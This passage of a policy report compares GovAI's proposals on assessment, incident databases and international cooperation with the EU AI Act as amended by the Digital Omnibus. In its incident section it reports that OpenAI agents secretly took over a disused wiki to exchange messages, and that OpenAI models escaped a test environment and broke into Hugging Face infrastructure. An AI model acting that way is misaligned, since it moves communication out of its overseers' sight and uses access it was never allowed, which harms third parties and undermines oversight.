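Under GovAI's proposal, the company would have to take the program to an independent assessor before selling it. The assessor might examine the training data and run the program on applications that differ only in the school attended. If the assessor found the problem, the company would have to fix it before any employer could use the program. Whether the assessor found it would depend on the methods used, which GovAI did not specify.

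Under the AI Act, the company has to look for such biases itself. Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus added, allows it to use data on ethnicity to do this if other data would not be enough and the company protects the ethnicity data properly. Once the company has completed the internal control procedure, signed a declaration that the program complies, attached the CE mark and registered the program in an EU database, it can start selling the program. An authority may inspect the program later, perhaps after a complaint, but by then employers may have rejected people because of its scores.

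These duties start on 2 December 2027. A program already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling the unchanged program to new customers. If the program is meant for public authorities, the company has until August 2030 to comply. A company with a finished product therefore has a reason to launch it before the duties start.

### Standards and research

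Both schemes need an agreed way to tell whether a system passes. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but gives no figure, because the right level differs between, for example, a tumour detector and a recruitment tool. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover.

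The Commission requested the AI standards in 2023 and originally wanted them by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date. The first public consultation on a draft, which covered quality management, began in October 2025. In July 2026, the European Union cited the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Until the standards are ready, a provider under internal control has to decide for itself what the requirements mean and whether it has met them. In biometrics, however, a provider with no standards or common specifications to follow must go to a notified body instead of assessing itself.

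The Digital Omnibus made the procedure easier for smaller companies. They can submit technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept, and more of them can meet parts of the quality management requirements in a simpler way. The Omnibus also made the Commission's AI Office responsible for outside assessments of certain systems, such as biometric systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model behind them. Notified bodies will still carry out these assessments, on the Commission's behalf and at the provider's expense.

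GovAI asked the Commission to fund research on testing and verification. It quoted a 2019 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that testing was "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI was safe. GovAI added that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software behaves as intended, could not yet be applied to machine learning. This claim was slightly too strong, because in 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford had proved some properties of small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, though nobody could do the same for large models.

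Testing has since become a routine part of AI development, and providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk are now legally required to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The EU and its member states have also put more than €220 million into facilities where companies can test AI for healthcare, manufacturing, farming and cities. But it is still unclear what a test can prove about an opaque system. Jacobs and colleagues still wanted assessors to examine the organisation behind such a system because testing the product was not enough.

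GovAI's second request was for research on interpretability, which aims to explain how a model reaches its results. It expected this research to make assessments more reliable and to help injured people prove that a model had caused their injury. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, addresses the problem of proof in another way. A court can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. This helps claimants even if nobody understands the model, but it doesn't help assessors predict what the model will do.

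The third request was for social science research on the effects of AI and how to govern it, so that authorities could judge its impact on society as well as investigate individual cases. Such research needs data as well as money. Freshfields notes that the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to give approved researchers access to data. The AI Act gives researchers no similar right for high-risk systems, so anyone studying how recruitment software affects hiring across Europe would generally need its providers and the employers who use it to cooperate.

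## Incident reporting, review of the rules and international cooperation

Some faults in an AI system appear only once people use it, even if it was carefully tested before sale. To learn from these faults, GovAI wanted the EU to review the law regularly and consider a central database of AI incidents. It also made five recommendations on working with other countries.

### GovAI's incident database

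The database would collect cases of "undesired or unexpected and (potentially) harmful behaviour" by AI applications. The word "potentially" means that near misses would be included. For example, an AI system that helps run a power grid might issue a dangerous command that an operator cancels in time. Other grid operators with similar software would want to know about this even though nobody was hurt.

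GovAI expected national authorities and independent testing centres to learn from incident reports how AI systems commonly fail. For example, an assessor who had read about several recruitment programs that marked down people with career breaks would know to test the next one for the same fault. The Commission could use the reports to judge whether the law covered the right uses and set the right requirements.

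GovAI thought companies might be reluctant to report incidents because a report could damage their reputation or harm them in other ways. It suggested keeping reports anonymous and secure, making reporting a legal duty, or paying developers, users and outsiders for reports ("bounties"). These remedies are hard to combine because an authority cannot enforce a duty to report, or ask follow-up questions, if it doesn't know who sent the report. American aviation avoids this problem by having NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, collect their confidential reports and remove the names, while the aviation regulator deals with violations. GovAI did not discuss whether its database should be separate from enforcement.

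GovAI's response offered two existing systems as models. The European Medicines Agency has a repository of periodic safety reports, in which drug companies regularly reassess the benefits and risks of their medicines. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs a system through which countries share reports of events at nuclear plants. Of the two, only the nuclear system collects reports of single events, as GovAI's proposed database would. The medicines agency's EudraVigilance database, which collects reports of suspected side effects, would have been a closer match than its repository. But periodic summaries may suit AI better than reports of single events, at least for small errors, because a program with millions of users makes too many mistakes for anyone to read a separate report on each.

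The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and research groups, had already started a database of this kind. GovAI wrote that widespread use would be crucial to the database's success.

### Serious incidents under Article 73

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* makes reporting a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems, but only for "serious incidents". Article 3(49) defines these as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to one of four outcomes:

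- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred, as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or that this is reasonably likely. Counting from the day the provider learned of the incident, the limit is 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete report first.

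The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Before telling the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and the national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident.

The EU AI Act avoids some double reporting. Under Article 73, makers of medical devices, and providers of listed systems with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, report only breaches of fundamental rights. This saves work but spreads reports of AI failures across different reporting systems. If a diagnostic program misses tumours and a patient dies, the report goes through the medical-device system, and an authority studying AI failures would have to look for it there.

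The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September and does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. According to the law firm Hunton, the draft counts wrong classifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as possible malfunctions. The list is broad, but a malfunction is reportable only if it leads to one of the four outcomes. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, notes that an indirect link is enough. The draft is narrower on fundamental rights, and A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that only significant, large-scale breaches would count. If a recruitment program unlawfully rejected one applicant, that would probably not qualify, even though the same fault might be affecting thousands of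 others not yet identified.

Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but providers probably have nothing to report under it until December 2027, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. Under the new Article 75(1a), providers of high-risk systems supervised by the Commission's AI Office will report to that office. These include systems built into the largest online platforms and many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office must pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. The Omnibus did not add a similar duty to inform the country where the harm occurred, where Article 73 normally sends reports first.

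### Near misses and lesser failures

The power-grid near miss would not be reportable under Article 73, because the operator prevented the harm. Even a blackout might not count if engineers restored the supply within hours, since the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. GovAI's database would also have covered such events. They are more common than disasters, so authorities could learn from them sooner.

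Providers will have some of this information, because Article 72 requires them to monitor how their high-risk systems perform after sale. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for their monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. But the results mostly stay with the provider. National authorities can ask for documents when they investigate a company, but the Act does not create a shared record of past failures that testing centres or other developers could consult.

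The Act's EU database, under Article 71, is a register of AI systems. It is easy to confuse with GovAI's proposal, but it does not record what went wrong with the systems. Providers enter details of most systems on the list of high-risk uses, and of systems they consider exempt from the high-risk category. The public can use it to find out, for example, that a recruitment program exists and who makes it. The Omnibus kept the duty to register exempt systems but shortened the form.

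### Incidents with general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate reporting duty, which already applies. Article 55 requires them to document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it, including 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

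The Commission has tried to reduce the reluctance to report that GovAI predicted. It published a reporting template in November 2025, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool that lets people who work with AI providers report suspected violations without going through their employer. The AI Office keeps these tips confidential, which is close to the protection GovAI suggested, but the tool covers only breaches of the law, not failures in general.

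Two incidents in 2026 tested the duty. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and exchanged messages there for two months, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. OpenAI also sent the Commission a report, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when it had arrived. TNW points out that nobody has shown any measurable harm, so it is unclear whether any deadline applied. GovAI's definition would have covered the episode because the behaviour was unexpected and potentially harmful.

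In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) write that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released, and they argue for stronger rules on sharing information. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how these rules apply when a model escapes from a closed test. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

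A legal duty to report also does little if the provider has not noticed the problem, as with the wiki. GovAI's idea of paying users and third parties for reports would help, since outsiders found that incident. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission itself requested details from OpenAI and Anthropic, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

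### Reviewing the rules

GovAI saw incident reports partly as evidence for revising the law. Its recommendation to "regularly review and amend" the rules was brief. GovAI trusted the Commission to evaluate the rules frequently under its own Better Regulation Guidelines, and did not suggest how often reviews should take place or what should trigger a change.

Article 112 of the Act, adopted in 2024, is more specific. Each year, the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. By August 2028 and every four years after that, it must evaluate whether the list of high-risk uses needs new areas and whether supervision works. It must also review the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

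The Commission can make some changes without a new law by adopting delegated acts, which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. It can add or remove high-risk uses within the existing areas, and update the required technical documentation, the assessment procedures and the criteria for models with systemic risk. It cannot use delegated acts to add a ban or remove the exemption for testing. If the Hugging Face incident shows that the exemption is too wide, Parliament and the Council will have to amend the Act.

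The Digital Omnibus already amended the Act before most of the high-risk duties had begun, an early example of the flexibility GovAI wanted.

The case in favour is that the EU responded to a practical problem. Besides the late standards, it cited member states' slowness in setting up their authorities and a heavier compliance burden than expected. Starting on time would have made companies follow rules whose technical details did not yet exist, under authorities that in some countries were not ready. The European Parliament said the changes would help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect by banning AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI systems for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, after such systems had spread widely.

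The case against the delay is that people lose protection in the meantime. Job applicants, for example, must wait another 16 months for the rules on recruitment software. Some of the loss will last longer because products already on the market are exempt. The delay also penalises companies that prepared on time, and gives others a reason to put off preparing in case there is another delay.

Some critics of the Act were disappointed for the opposite reason. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks they mainly gave the EU more time.

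The missing standards made the delay defensible, but GovAI had wanted evaluation and monitoring to guide changes to the rules, and for high-risk systems there was almost nothing to evaluate. The Commission also proposed the Omnibus without a full impact assessment, arguing that the changes were targeted and technical. The ban on sexual images fits GovAI's idea better, because lawmakers were responding to harm that had already occurred.

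Postponing the duties also delays the evidence for later reviews. Under Article 112's original timetable, the evaluation due in August 2028 would come only eight months after the duties begin for listed uses such as recruitment, and just as they begin for AI in regulated products. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where existing product-safety laws protect people well enough to replace some of the Act's requirements, which is before any provider of such products has had to comply with those requirements.

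### International cooperation

GovAI argued that competition for economic and military advantage pushes countries to favour speed over safety. Countries also share an interest in safe technology, but they need trust to act on it. GovAI's five recommendations were mostly for technical cooperation, which is easier to arrange than a treaty. The EU has since become more ambitious. Uuk reports that in November 2026 it was seeking a global agreement on AI through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

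GovAI first wanted experts and policymakers from the major powers to develop a shared understanding of AI's risks. Its model was the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists met informally during the Cold War. GovAI thought these meetings had very likely contributed to several arms control agreements. The nearest official counterpart is the International AI Safety Report, in which experts from many countries summarise the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. Its second edition launched at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (EU AI Act Newsletter, 2026). A public report can give governments common terms and facts, but it does not let rivals speak frankly in private. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought together Chinese and Western scientists since 2023, are closer to Pugwash in that respect.

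The second recommendation was to exchange good practice on assessing, testing and regulating AI. Government testing bodies now do some of this through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which was founded in 2024 and renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. The AI Office represents the EU in the network. Members have tested models together to compare their methods. China is not a member, although GovAI wanted exchange with "global players" and not only allies.

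China takes part in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which is partly why GovAI wanted the EU to do more in both. The two bodies have a joint committee on AI, and in 2023 they published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. European standards bodies can adopt international standards, but they drafted a separate one for quality management under the AI Act. The Act aims to protect people from risks posed by a product, while ISO/IEC 42001 mainly covers how an organisation manages its own risks and objectives. Because the EU also needs standards that fit its own law, influencing global standards is harder than GovAI's short recommendation suggests.

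The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has come closest to creating an international incident database. Its AI Incidents Monitor gathers cases from news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists do not hear about. In 2025 the OECD also published a voluntary common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident. The OECD's definitions include "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm, and so cover the near misses that Article 73 leaves out. The European Commission said that it sought to align its draft guidance with both the monitor and the framework. Common criteria would make national reports comparable, but governments would still have to collect the reports and agree to share them. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems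 for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

GovAI's last recommendation was to open the White Paper's proposed "lighthouse" research centre to partners outside Europe, on the model of the physics laboratory CERN and the fusion project ITER, and to concentrate its work on problems such as interpretability. The European Commission wanted the centre to attract talent and coordinate Europe's existing AI research centres, which it said were too scattered to compete with the leading institutes. Under GovAI's proposal, rival countries would share the cost of research that benefits everyone. Such cooperation is possible, since China, Russia and the United States are all members of ITER, but that project is many years late and far over budget.

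The closest thing to the lighthouse centre is RAISE (the Resource for AI Science in Europe), a virtual institute that pools computing power, data, funding and researchers. The Commission launched it as a pilot in November 2025. RAISE mainly aims to strengthen European science, both by developing AI and by using it in other fields, whereas GovAI had proposed a joint project with other powers on making AI trustworthy.
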